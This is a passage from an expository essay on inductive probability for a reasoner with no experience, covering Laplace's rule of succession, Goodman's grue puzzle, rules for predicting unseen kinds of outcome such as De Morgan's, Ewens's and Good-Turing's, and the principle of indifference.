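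A newcomer with no particular pattern in mind could keep two counts, one for presses that follow a light and one for presses that follow darkness, and apply Laplace's rule to each. In the alternating record, light followed darkness five times out of five. The last press was dark, so the rule gives a probability of 6/7 that the next will produce light. This reasoner's credences are partially exchangeable, which Schwarz roughly defines as staying the same under certain transformations of the sequence.

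None of these tests helps when the light has come on at all ten presses. Ten identical results have only one possible order, so they cannot be used to tell whether order matters. A newcomer who has seen only successes must rely on what it assumed before the first press to treat the presses as repetitions.

### Cutting time into trials

An earthquake record doesn't divide into trials the way the button's history divides into presses, so the probability depends on the period chosen as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. Two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the probability of another ten quiet years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21.

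If the decade consists of N quiet periods, the next period is quiet with probability (N+1)/(N+2), the one after that with probability (N+2)/(N+3), and so on up to 2N/(2N+1). Multiplied together, these fractions cancel to leave

(N+1)/(2N+1)

which falls towards 1/2 as the periods get shorter.

| Length of a trial | Probability of a quiet decade before watching | Probability of a second quiet decade after the first |
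|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One year | 1/11 | 11/21, or 0.524 |
| One month | 1/121 | 121/241, or 0.502 |

The middle column shows why the seismologists disagree. A uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake in any given month implies near certainty that the decade will bring at least one, though it might look like an admission of ignorance. The seismologists used the same formula but started with very different opinions about earthquakes. One quiet decade brings those opinions surprisingly close together.

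The remedy that Sevilla and Erdil propose is to drop trials altogether and work with a rate λ, the average number of earthquakes per unit of time. Earthquakes then follow a Poisson process, in which they occur independently of one another at this constant rate. A reasoner with no idea of the rate should hold the same prior whether it measures time in months or in years. Only a density proportional to 1/λ meets this condition. It gives the range from 0.01 to 0.1 earthquakes a year the same weight as the range from 0.1 to 1. After S earthquakes in a period of length T, the probability of none in a further period t works out as

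(1 + t/T)^(−S)

which depends only on the ratio of the two periods.

If there have been no earthquakes, this formula gives a probability of 1 that there will never be any. The density 1/λ adds up to infinity instead of 1, and a record without earthquakes leaves infinite weight on rates close to zero. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary earthquake, which changes the exponent to −(S+1). The seismologists' answer is then 1/2, the same limit that Laplace's rule approaches as the trials get shorter. If the reasoner deliberately starts the period at the first known earthquake, that earthquake does not count as evidence, much as Price refused to count the first sunrise.

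The imaginary earthquake has a large effect when the record is short. In one of Sevilla and Erdil's examples, Chile had three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in about twelve years, counting from the first. The density 1/λ alone gives a probability of 38% that the next seven and a half years bring none, while Laplace's rule applied month by month gives 24%. Adding the imaginary earthquake to the continuous method would lower its 38% to 23%, so most of the gap comes from that addition and very little from dividing time into months. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the addition makes low rates unlikely, and that their rule gives poor guidance where there is reason to expect a long wait.

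They also describe Jonas Moss's proposal to pick one natural unit of time, use the uniform prior for that unit, and convert it for every other unit. This removes the inconsistency. Someone who picks the decade gets 2/3 even when counting in days. But a reasoner without experience has no grounds for thinking that a decade is more natural than a day, and the density 1/λ has the advantage of not requiring a choice of unit.

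### Grue

Even when it is clear what the trials are, a reasoner has to decide in what respect they are alike. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that this choice can change the prediction. Suppose we call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. The puzzle is why this should lead us to expect that the next emerald will be green rather than grue, and therefore blue.

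The same trick works with the button. A press counts as a "lark" if it is one of the first ten and the light comes on, or if it is a later one and the light stays off. If the light comes on at each of the first ten presses, all ten are also larks. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 11/12 for light at the eleventh press if the newcomer counts lights, and 11/12 for darkness if it counts larks. These cannot both be right, because the probabilities of two exclusive outcomes would add up to 22/12, which is more than 1.

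In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober divides Goodman's puzzle into a question about generalisations, such as whether all emeralds are green, and a question about the next emerald. The newcomer needs to answer the question about the next case, and exchangeability gives an answer only after the newcomer has chosen whether to treat lights or larks as repeating. Suppose the newcomer's credences are exchangeable for lights and, following Laplace, make every total number of lights equally probable. Ten larks followed by a non-lark are eleven lights, which have a probability of 1/12. A non-lark followed by ten larks is nine lights with darkness at either end, which has a probability of 1/660. Both sequences contain ten larks and one non-lark, so the same credences are not exchangeable for larks.

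Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions and have used "grue" in none. That may describe how adults choose, but a newcomer has no record of predictions to consult. Simplicity looks more promising, since only the definition of a lark has to mention the tenth press. Goodman replied that this depends on which terms one starts with. Someone who grew up with larks and non-larks would define a light as a lark up to the tenth press and a non-lark afterwards.

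Neth, in *Random Emeralds*, argues that the puzzle loses its force when the emeralds come up at random. Suppose we know that we are about to draw one green and one blue emerald. If we draw at random, and an emerald's colour gives us no information about when it will turn up, we have no reason to expect the green one first. Our credences must then be exchangeable for green, which limits the probability of gruesome hypotheses. With ten emeralds to draw, the hypothesis that the first five are green and the rest blue describes one of 252 equally probable orders of five green and five blue emeralds, so its probability is at most 1/252. Exchangeability sets no such limit on the hypothesis that all ten are green.

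Someone who thinks in terms of grue cannot run the argument backwards. With two emeralds, exchangeability for grue would require two green ones to be exactly as probable as two blue ones. Random drawing does not require this, because we might have reason to think that blue emeralds are more common. Neth concludes that the difference between green and grue lies in what we believe about colour and order, whatever words we use. A believer in grue has to hold that an emerald's colour can help predict when a random draw will pick it, which is hard to accept.

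This is a good reply for emeralds in a bag, but nobody draws the presses of a button at random. They come in a fixed order, so no shuffling could break a link between a press's position and its result. The conditions can fail even with emeralds. Neth remarks that green ones might be lighter and lie nearer the surface, so that miners reach them first. Moreland, in *On Projecting Grue*, holds that nobody can rule out predicates like "grue" in advance, since the question is always in what ways a given sample is random. *Goodman's Paradox* likewise leaves the choice to background knowledge and gives imaginary cases in which it would be reasonable to project "grue" and not "green". This is sensible advice for people who have background knowledge, but a reasoner without experience has none.

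The newcomer could instead spread its credence over several ways of grouping events and let the results decide between them. Suppose it has seen ten lights from one button and is about to press another across the room. If both buttons belong in one count, the probability of light is 11/12. If the second needs a count of its own, it is 1/2. With equal credence in the two groupings, the newcomer arrives at

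1/2 × 11/12 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 17/24

or about 0.71. A light then raises its credence in the shared count from 1/2 to 11/17, while darkness would lower it to 1/7. This seems the best available answer to Venn's questions about the ocean, the season and the species of shark. The reasoner doesn't have to know beforehand which differences matter, as long as it keeps several possibilities open.

Larks are harder to deal with, because lights and larks have coincided on every press so far. Equal credence in the two would give the newcomer a probability of 1/2 for light at the eleventh press. But if the result can reverse after the tenth press, it can also reverse after the third or the fiftieth. Suppose the newcomer gives equal credence to a reversal after each of the first hundred presses, with no special credence for plain lights. Ten lights count heavily against nearly all the early reversals, and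 of the rest, only the reversal after the tenth press makes darkness more likely than light at the eleventh. The probability of light is then about 0.91, slightly below Laplace's 11/12. Spreading credence this way protects the newcomer against any single gruesome rule, provided it did not give that rule extra credence in advance.

The protection depends on having started with lights as the basic category. A newcomer that started with larks, and spread its credence over reversals of larks, would expect darkness with the same confidence. *The New Riddle of Induction*, an online forum post, argues that there is a neutral way of classifying colours, and that a reasoner who cannot be certain its own way is the neutral one may still give that possibility significantly higher credence. A reasoner that started with larks could make the same claim for larks, but after an eleventh light it would have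 lost a bet on darkness at 11 to 1.

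## Listing the possible outcomes when some are unknown

Once the newcomer has decided that ten presses belong in one count, it still has to list the possible outcomes of each press. So far its list has had two entries, light and no light. Laplace's rule also has a version for longer lists, and the length of the list affects the probabilities it gives.

### The rule for several outcomes

Suppose a trial can turn out in t different ways, and outcome i has occurred n_i times in n trials. Its probability at the next trial is

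(n_i+1)/(n+t)

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) traces this version to a memoir that Laplace published in 1781. The formula follows from a uniform prior over all the ways of dividing a total chance of 1 among the t outcomes. Johnson later derived it by assuming that every possible set of totals is equally likely. With three outcomes and two trials, there are six such sets, three in which one outcome occurs twice and three in which two different outcomes occur once each. Two reds therefore have a probability of 1/6. Since the first red had a probability of 1/3, a second red after it has a probability of 1/2, as the formula gives.

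The rule adds one imaginary trial for every entry on the list, so a list of t entries has a prior weight of t. A newcomer who splits "no light" into nine kinds of result, such as a buzz, a click or complete stillness, has ten entries including "light", and therefore ten imaginary trials.

| Entries on the list | Light at the first press | Light after ten lights | Light after 1,000 lights |
|---|---|---|---|
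| 2 | 1/2 | 11/12 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 11/20 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 0.910 |

Splitting outcomes can also raise the probability of a light, even though the button is the same. If the newcomer counts darkness as one outcome and divides light into nine colours, the probability of a light of some colour starts at 9/10 and rises to 19/20 after ten red lights.

The newcomer could keep its original figures of 1/2 and 11/12 by giving each of the nine kinds of darkness only a ninth of an imaginary trial. But this treats light against no light as the basic division, and the newcomer would need a reason for that. Zabell argues that logic could settle the list of outcomes only if we had an ultimate language that matched reality one to one, and we have none.

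### Price's die

Price considered an unknown list of outcomes before Laplace wrote on the subject. In his appendix to Bayes's essay, he imagines a die about whose sides we know nothing, not even their number. Any side we name in advance is "in the highest degree improbable" at the first throw, because infinitely many sides could turn up. Like the first sunrise, the first throw shows only that such a result is possible, so the calculation begins with the second. If the same side turns up again, the odds are 3 to 1 that the die has more sides of that sort than of all others together.

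Price applied this to nature in general. He wrote that before all experience, it would be "improbable as infinite to one" that any particular effect we had imagined would follow when we first put wood into a fire. On this view, a newcomer who thought of a light before the first press should give it a probability of practically zero, not 1/2.

The rule for t outcomes matches Price's view of the first throw, since 1/t falls towards zero as the list grows. But the probability of another light after ten lights, 11/(10+t), also falls towards zero, so a newcomer with an endless list would never learn to expect the light. Price avoids this by making a new list after the first throw, with one entry for the side that turned up and one for everything else. Ten lights then give the 10/11 found earlier.

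Changing the list after seeing a result looks like cheating, because a reasoner could then choose whichever list suits the result. A single set of credences, held from the start, does lead to Price's figures, but Price doesn't show this, and mathematicians took two centuries to find such a set.

### De Morgan's extra category

De Morgan proposed a simpler way to leave room for the unknown in his *Essay on Probabilities* of 1838, which Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, calls probably the oldest explicit rule for predicting novelty. He added one entry to the list, for anything not yet seen. A listed outcome then has the probability

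(n_i+1)/(n+t+1)

and something new has the probability 1/(n+t+1). In one of his examples, player A has won 13 games out of 20 and player B has won 7. If one of them must win, A's probability for the next game is 14/22. If a draw is possible, it is 14/23, and the draw gets 1/23. For the button, a newcomer who lists light, darkness and "something else" gives light 1/3 at the first press and 11/13 after ten lights.

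De Morgan noticed that his rule leads to a paradox. If a hundred draws from a box produce the letter A 49 times, B 37 times and C 14 times, his rule gives odds of 103 to 1 that the next draw will be A, B or C. But someone who recorded only that every draw was a letter gets odds of 101 to 1 that the next will be a letter. This seems impossible, because A, B and C are all letters, so drawing a letter must be at least as probable as drawing A, B or C. De Morgan replied that the two figures apply to people with different knowledge, and that the paradox arises only when the better informed person pretends to know as little as the other.

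That removes the contradiction, since two people may well disagree, but it doesn't explain why the better informed person should be more confident by exactly this amount. If the hundred draws had produced all 26 letters, De Morgan's rule would give odds of 126 to 1 against anything new. The rule makes this person expect less new variety the more he has already seen, which seems backwards.

A second difficulty is what to do when a new kind of result appears. De Morgan later took t to be the number of kinds seen so far, so that each discovery lengthens the list. The probability of a sequence then depends on the order of its results, so the trials are no longer exchangeable. If a reasoner who starts with an empty list sees two results of one kind and then a new kind, the probability of that pattern is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. If the new kind comes second and the third result matches the first, the probability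 is 1/3 × 2/5 = 2/15.

Zabell uses an urn model to repair the rule. The urn starts with a single black ball, plus one ball of a different colour for each kind known beforehand. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they return it with an extra ball, which has the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured and a new colour if it was black. After n_i appearances, a kind known from the start has n_i+1 balls, while a kind discovered along the way has n_i.

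Suppose the newcomer had thought of light and darkness beforehand, and ten presses produce five lights, two buzzes, a click, a puff of smoke and a bell. The urn now holds thirteen balls: six for light, one for darkness, two for the buzz, one each for the click, the smoke and the bell, and the black ball. The probability of another new kind of outcome is 1/13.

### Kinds without names

A reasoner without experience has thought of no kinds beforehand, so its urn begins with only the black ball. The first result is certain to be new. After ten lights there are ten balls for light and one black ball, which gives 10/11 for another light, exactly Price's figure. If the black ball counts as θ ordinary balls, the rule becomes

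- a kind seen n_i times: n_i/(n+θ)
- a new kind: θ/(n+θ)

This is the Ewens rule. The geneticist Warren Ewens published the formula behind it in 1972, in work on population genetics.

The rule can also be derived from an ordinary list of outcomes. If each of t outcomes has a number a of imaginary trials instead of one, the probability of outcome i is (n_i+a)/(n+ta). As t grows and a shrinks, with ta fixed at θ, the probability of a kind already seen approaches n_i/(n+θ). Each unseen kind has a probability close to zero, but their total probability approaches θ/(n+θ). With a thousand outcomes and a thousandth of an imaginary trial for each, the probability of another light after ten lights is 10.001/11, close to the limit of 10/11.

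But what are these credences about, if the newcomer cannot name the outcomes? Zabell's answer, based on work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman, is that they are about which trials will match. Three presses can match in five ways, and with θ = 1 the probabilities are:

| Pattern | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three results alike | 1/3 |
| First two alike, third different | 1/6 |
| First and third alike, second different | 1/6 |
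| Last two alike, first different | 1/6 |
| All three different | 1/6 |

The newcomer can hold these credences without any idea of lights or buzzes. The three patterns with two matching results have the same probability, so the order of the trials makes no difference. Kingman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for such patterns. The newcomer's credences amount to a prior over the frequencies of the most common kind of result, the second most common, and so on, whatever those kinds turn out to be.

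This also shows that Price did not cheat. With θ = 1, the probability that the n results after the first all match it is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1), the same as the uniform prior gives for n successes in n trials. So a newcomer can hold one set of credences from the start and, after the first result, be in Price's position of knowing only that the chance of that result recurring lies somewhere between 0 and 1.

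Zabell concludes that De Morgan's answer is "far from arbitrary", because it comes from the standard ignorance prior for patterns of this kind. That is true of the rule's form, but ignorance doesn't make θ equal to 1. With θ = 10, ten lights would give a probability of only 1/2 for another light.

The form also has a weakness, because its probability of something new doesn't depend on how varied the results have been. With θ = 1, that probability at the eleventh press is 1/11 after either ten lights or ten different results, though most people would expect more surprises in the second case. Schipper discusses a more general rule with a second number, α, between 0 and 1. After n results of k kinds, the probability of a new kind is (αk+θ)/(n+θ), and the probability of a kind seen n_i times is (n_i−α)/(n+θ). With α = 1/2 and θ = 1, the probability of something new is 3/22 after ten lights and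 12/22 after ten different results.

A newcomer can get a similar effect by being unsure of θ. Suppose it gives equal credence to θ = 1 and θ = 100. The probability that the first ten results are all of different kinds is about 0.65 if θ is 100 and less than one in three million if θ is 1. After seeing ten such results, the newcomer is almost certain of the larger value and gives a probability of about 0.91 that the next result will be a new kind.

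### Counting what has appeared only once

Alan Turing found another way to use the variety in a record while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. His statistical assistant, I. J. Good, developed it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). The Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen kinds is

t1/n

where t1 is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. (*Estimation of the Sample Size* gives it in the equivalent form 1 − t1/n, for the share that belongs to kinds already seen.)

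The reasoning is that if order carries no information, each of the ten results was equally likely to have come last. In the mixed record above, only the click, the smoke and the bell appeared exactly once, so only those three results would have been new if they had come last. That suggests a probability of about 3/10 that the next result will be something new, compared with 1/11 under the Ewens rule with θ = 1.

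Turing's idea was that we can learn about one kind from the counts of the others. Zabell illustrates this with a die known to be biased towards one face, with the other five equally likely. Suppose the first face has come up 20 times in 100 throws. If the other faces came up 16 times each, the first is probably the favoured one, and its chance is about 0.2. If another face came up 40 times, that face is the favoured one. The other 60 throws are then divided among five equally likely faces, so the first face's chance is about 0.12.

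The estimate is most useful where there are many rare kinds. Gale and Sampson point out that simple frequencies give every unseen species a probability of zero, which is too low for any species that exists. Adding a constant to every count, as Laplace's rule does, avoids the zeros. But Orlitsky and Suresh (2015), in *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, report that such rules often perform poorly in practice, despite being close to the best possible in the worst case. Even a large record can miss many kinds. Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, count 31,534 different words in Shakespeare's works, 14,376 of which he used only once, and conclude that he knew at least 35,000 more.

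The estimate fails, though, when the newcomer most needs help. Before the first press, it is 0/0, which is undefined. After one press, the only kind seen has appeared once, so the estimate gives a new kind probability 1 on the second press. After ten lights, no kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimate gives a new kind probability 0 on the next press.

| Rule | Light after ten lights | New kind after ten lights | New kind after the mixed record | What the reasoner needs beforehand |
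|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, two outcomes | 11/12 | 0 | No answer | A complete list |
| De Morgan, as repaired, light and darkness known | 11/13 | 1/13 | 1/13 | A partial list |
| Ewens, θ = 1 | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 | A value for θ |
| Good-Turing | 1 | 0 | 3/10 | No list, but a long and varied record |

The Ewens rule requires the least information from a reasoner without experience, because it uses a single number instead of a list of possible outcomes. But every rule in the table assumes that the reasoner can tell whether two results are of the same kind. Zabell reports that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw that a theory of unknown kinds could be built on the relation "belongs to the same species as", but put the idea aside as too complicated for its time. A reasoner who can't tell whether a dim light is the same kind of result as a bright one can't use any of these rules. Grue raises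 the same difficulty about outcomes as it did about trials.

### Never giving a possibility zero

A newcomer with only light and darkness on its list has in effect given a buzz a probability of zero. If the button then buzzes, Bayes's theorem gives no answer, because it requires dividing by that zero. A theory with a prior probability of zero, like the exceptionless law under the uniform prior, stays at zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million, even for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind. He called this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule allows probabilities of 0 and 1 only for statements that are false or true by logic.

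The rule is easy to follow when the list of outcomes is short. Infinitely many outcomes cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. The newcomer would have to favour some over others, for instance by giving them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but it has no reason to put any of them first.

Outcomes that the newcomer cannot describe are a different problem. Zabell distinguishes an event that we have considered and judged impossible from one whose existence we never suspected. Cromwell's rule is a warning against judging an event impossible, but in the second case we made no judgement. Nobody can assign a probability of one in a million to a thing they have no concept of. Schipper explains that the newcomer can, however, assign a probability to "something new".

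A "something new" entry prevents the division by zero, but it is less informative than a specific entry. A newcomer who had listed buzzes could have considered how probable a buzz would be if the lamp were failing, and so learned about the lamp from hearing one. With only "something new" on its list, it learns that something new has happened and must still decide what to do with its other credences.

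Economists have proposed a principle called "reverse" Bayesianism, under which discovering a new outcome leaves the relative probabilities of the known outcomes unchanged. Schipper proves that the Ewens rule satisfies this principle. With θ = 1, after eight presses that gave light and two that gave darkness, the probability of light is 8/11 and that of darkness is 2/11. If the next press produces a buzz, these probabilities fall to 8/12 and 2/12, so light is still four times as probable as darkness. An electrician who heard the buzz might suspect a loose connection and expect darkness. The newcomer has no grounds for that suspicion, so keeping the ratio seems reasonable until it has heard a few more buzzes and seen what follows them.

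## Choosing what to treat as equally likely

The newcomer has decided that all the presses belong in one count and that each ends in light or darkness. It must still divide its credence over what might happen. Under the principle of indifference, each possibility gets equal credence, but the newcomer must first choose which possibilities to compare. They could be sequences of results, total numbers of lights, or values of the chance of light. Spreading credence equally over one of these sets usually makes it unequal over another.

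### Sequences or totals

Three presses can produce eight sequences, with a total of zero to three lights. One newcomer gives each sequence a credence of 1/8. Another gives each total a credence of 1/4 and splits it evenly among the sequences with that total.

| Results of three presses | Equal credence for sequences | Equal credence for totals |
|---|---|---|
| LLL | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| LLD, LDL, DLL | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
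| LDD, DLD, DDL | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| DDD | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Both newcomers start with a probability of 1/2 for light at the first press. If the light comes on, four of the eight sequences remain, and two of them have a light at the second press, so the first newcomer stays at 1/2. For the second newcomer, the sequences that begin with a light initially had a total probability of 1/4 + 3 × 1/12 = 1/2, and those that begin with two lights had 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. Its probability for light at the second press is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. After another light, the first newcomer is still at 1/2, while the second is at 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4, the value given by Laplace's rule.

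The first newcomer will never learn, however long it presses, because it gave every record followed by a light the same credence as that record followed by darkness. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with an island where the first hundred birds are all green. A visitor who then expects the next bird to be green must have started with more credence in 101 green birds than in 100 green birds followed by a red one. Treating all sequences as equally likely gives these two the same probability. Under Laplace's rule their probabilities are 1/102 and 1/10,302, so the first is 101 times as probable.

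Giving every sequence equal credence is a stronger assumption than it may look, because it produces the same probabilities as certainty that p is 1/2. Before a thousand presses, a newcomer that treats the sequences alike is more than 99.8% sure that the total will be between 450 and 550. A newcomer that treats the totals alike gives that range a probability of about 10%.

In *The Laws of Thought* (1854), the English logician George Boole argued against Laplace's followers that when we fill a gap in our data with an assumption, the answer depends on which assumption we choose. Laplace's rule follows if all ratios of white to black balls in an urn are equally probable. But if all ways of colouring the individual balls are equally probable, the probability of drawing white stays at 1/2 whatever the earlier draws were. Some philosophers accepted this second assumption, which rules out learning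 from the draws. Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, names Charles Sanders Peirce, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Keynes among them.

Carnap gave the two choices their standard names in 1950. A state description says which properties each individual has, so for three presses it is one of the eight sequences. A structure description says only how many individuals have each property, so here it is one of the four totals. Carnap's measure m† gives every state description the same weight. His measure m* gives every structure description the same weight, then divides that weight evenly among the state descriptions that fit it. Each measure leads to a confirmation function, c† or c*, which gives the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence. With two possible outcomes, c* gives Laplace's rule.

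Carnap rejected c† because using it would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He recommended c* instead, though he later withdrew his support for it. His objection is a good reason for anyone who wants to learn from experience to avoid c†, but it doesn't show that ignorance favours c*. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) defends the uniform distribution against Carnap, drawing on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that different inductive rules correspond to different prior information. On this account, Laplace's rule needs the further premise that the trials share an unknown chance whose values are all equally probable. This is a fair description of what Laplace did, but it means that his rule follows from an assumption about buttons rather than from knowing nothing about them.

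*The Principles of Probability* (2025) states the principle of indifference more exactly, as a rule of predicate logic under which a systematic change of names should leave probabilities unchanged. Both measures in the table pass this test, because neither column changes when the presses are renumbered or the words "light" and "dark" are exchanged. This version of the principle avoids contradiction, but it doesn't determine which column the newcomer should use. The same work calls the principle a natural condition but not a required part of inductive logic.

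The usual argument for the principle has the same difficulty. As Huemer presents it, a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe a proposition. If the newcomer has no reason to prefer A to B, it must have as much reason to believe one as the other, so the two are equally probable. But the newcomer has no reason to prefer LLL to LLD, LDL or DLL, and no reason to prefer a total of three lights to a total of two. If the options had to be equally probable in both cases, LLL would be as probable as each of the other three sequences, and also as probable as those three together. That is possible only if all four have a probability of zero.

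De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, suggests that the argument goes wrong in taking a lack of evidence to support both sides equally, when it supports no particular credence at all. This seems right about the choice between the columns, since a newcomer has no evidence that either sequences or totals should be treated as equally likely.

### The scale of the chance

Suppose the newcomer instead treats all possible chances as equally likely. It could spread its credence evenly over p, as Laplace did. But it could also consider the chance that the next two presses both produce light, which is p². This can also be anything from 0 to 1, and the newcomer knows nothing about it either.

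A uniform prior on p² gives p a density of 2p, so high values get more credence than low ones. The probability of light at the first press is the average of p under this density:

∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

The probability of two lights is the average of p², which is 1/2. After one light, the probability of another is therefore 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 3/4. The uniform prior on p gave 1/2 and 2/3. Other choices move the answers further:

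| Quantity with a uniform prior | First press | After one light | After ten lights | After ten dark presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a light (p) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 11/12 | 1/12 |
| Chance of two lights in a row | 2/3 | 3/4 | 12/13 | 2/13 |
| Chance of two dark presses in a row | 1/3 | 1/2 | 11/13 | 1/13 |
| Chance of ten lights in a row | 10/11 | 11/12 | 20/21 | 10/21 |

A uniform prior on p² has the same effect as starting from a uniform prior on p and having already seen one light. A uniform prior on the chance of ten lights in a row has the effect of nine lights. The newcomer could thus hold quite a strong opinion about the button while sincerely describing itself as having none. (The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a prior that comes out the same on every scale, though it has a different prior weight from Laplace's.)

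The same puzzle arises with ordinary quantities. Huemer describes a driver, Sue, who has covered 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all durations are equally probable, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But Sue's average speed must have been between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and the trip took less than an hour and a half if her speed was above 66.7. If all speeds are equally probable, the probability is 2/3.

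Huemer has some sympathy with the reply that only some ways of dividing the possibilities deserve to be taken seriously, but points out that it doesn't help here, since equal credence for sequences is not an artificial choice. Nor is it artificial to ask how likely two lights in a row are. An artificial choice would be to divide the possibilities for a playing card in someone's pocket into a three, a four and anything else, and then divide the fours into clubs and the rest. That would give the four of clubs a probability of 1/6, but nobody would choose this division, because the division into 52 cards is so much more natural.

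### What the newcomer must already know

Zabell singles out Boole and the German physiologist Johannes von Kries, who published in 1886, as especially effective critics of the principle of indifference. Defenders commonly answered the paradoxes by saying that the principle applies only to someone who knows nothing about the event, but such a person could not even describe the event.

Jevons offered the proposition that "a platythliptic coefficient is positive" as a case of complete ignorance. He thought we should give it a probability of 1/2, since we have no idea what "platythliptic" means. Keynes replied that we know a good deal about "coefficient" and "positive". He also asked whether every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic. If three of those statements exclude one another, their probabilities would add up to 3/2, although a listener who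 knows no Arabic couldn't notice the mistake. Zabell concludes more generally that understanding the words that describe an event already requires some knowledge about it.

The newcomer must likewise know what light is before it can ask about the light. This knowledge doesn't by itself make light more probable than darkness, since one can understand the word and still have no information about this button. But it undermines the claim that 1/2 comes from ignorance alone, because the newcomer must at least know that the alternatives are "light" and "no light". A different set of alternatives would have given a different number, as with the nine kinds of darkness.

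Von Kries and others therefore turned to the principle of cogent reason, under which alternatives are equally probable when we know something about them and know the same about each. Someone who has measured a die and found its six sides alike has a cogent reason to treat them as equally probable, but someone who has only heard that an object has six sides does not. Zabell notes that this was really Laplace's position too, since Laplace wrote that probability depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge.

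The principle deals well with Jevons's example and with the Arabic statements. It also supports the uniform prior for the ball that Bayes imagined on a level table, because we know that equal strips of the table are alike. But the newcomer knows nothing about the button that makes a chance between 0.3 and 0.4 like one between 0.9 and 1, so the principle gives the newcomer no starting point.

A second weakness is that the principle is hard to state without circularity. If "the same knowledge about each" means only that our knowledge doesn't make one alternative more probable, then the principle amounts to saying that equally probable alternatives are equally probable. Zabell concludes that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so. He quotes the English mathematician Robert Leslie Ellis's *ex nihilo nihil* ("nothing comes from nothing") to support his view that we have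 to put such judgements into a system of probabilities at the start, because logic can't supply them.

### Bayes's argument from the totals

Bayes himself defended the uniform prior in the scholium, or explanatory note, of his essay by arguing that we have no reason to expect one total rather than another. This argument has one advantage over assuming a uniform prior on p, because totals don't depend on the scale we use for chances. For example, a newcomer with a uniform prior on p² gives zero, one and two lights in two presses the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. It therefore expects more lights than dark presses, even if it claims to be ignorant, and we can see this from the probabilities of the totals without looking at p.

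If all totals of lights are equally likely for every number of presses, the prior must be uniform. The probability of n lights in n presses is the average of p^n, so this average must be 1/(n+1) for every n, and the averages of all the powers of p together determine the prior. The condition has to hold for every number of presses, not just the first few. Suppose a newcomer is sure that p is either 0.211 or 0.789, with credence 1/2 in each. To the accuracy of these figures, it gives all the totals equal probability for one, two or three presses. Yet its probability of light will never rise above 0.789, even after a million lights. A person could easily feel indifferent about the totals in a few presses without having a view about the totals in a thousand.

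The premise that all totals are equally likely is no better justified than its rivals. Equal credence for sequences gives totals of zero, one, two and three lights in three presses the probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so a newcomer who starts from sequences will reject the premise. Bayes's argument can also contradict his own conclusion. If each pair of presses counts as a single trial that succeeds when both produce light, the newcomer has no more reason to expect one number of successes than another. By the same argument, all those numbers are equally probable. That requires a uniform prior on p², which is incompatible with a uniform prior on p.

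Bayes could answer that a double light is not an event about which we know nothing, since we know it consists of two single lights. This is sensible, but it relies on the single press being more basic than the pair, a premise that is not part of the argument from totals.

### Applying indifference to what explains the results

Huemer turns the idea that some facts are more basic than others into a general rule. When we can divide the possibilities in several ways, we should apply indifference to the possibilities that explain the others. Suppose someone has drawn a marble from a bag that may contain red, blue and green marbles, and has switched a lamp on if the marble was red and off if it was blue or green. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we treat its two states as equally likely, but 1/3 if we treat the three colors as equally likely. The second answer seems clearly better,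 and Huemer's explanation is that the marble's color determines the lamp's state. In the same way, Sue's speed determines how long her trip takes, so we should treat equal ranges of speed as equally likely and answer 2/3.

For a repeated event, the chance explains the results. The button produces many lights because its chance of light, p, is high, not the other way round. We should therefore treat the values of p, rather than the sequences of results, as equally likely, which gives Laplace's rule. The proposal also favours p over p², because the chance of two lights in a row (p²) depends on the chance of each, although Huemer doesn't discuss that case.

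This is the best of the arguments for the uniform prior, because it gives a reason for preferring chances to sequences that doesn't mention learning. But Huemer acknowledges that it requires rejecting the view, associated with Hume and later with the American philosopher David Lewis, that laws and chances only summarize the patterns in what happens. On that view, the individual results explain the chance, so Huemer's rule assigns equal credence to sequences and the newcomer never learns. Huemer counts this as a reason to reject the Humean view. That may be fair in a debate among people who already trust induction, but it doesn't help a newcomer trying to find out whether to expect past patterns to continue, because it uses the conclusion to support a premise that was meant to establish it.

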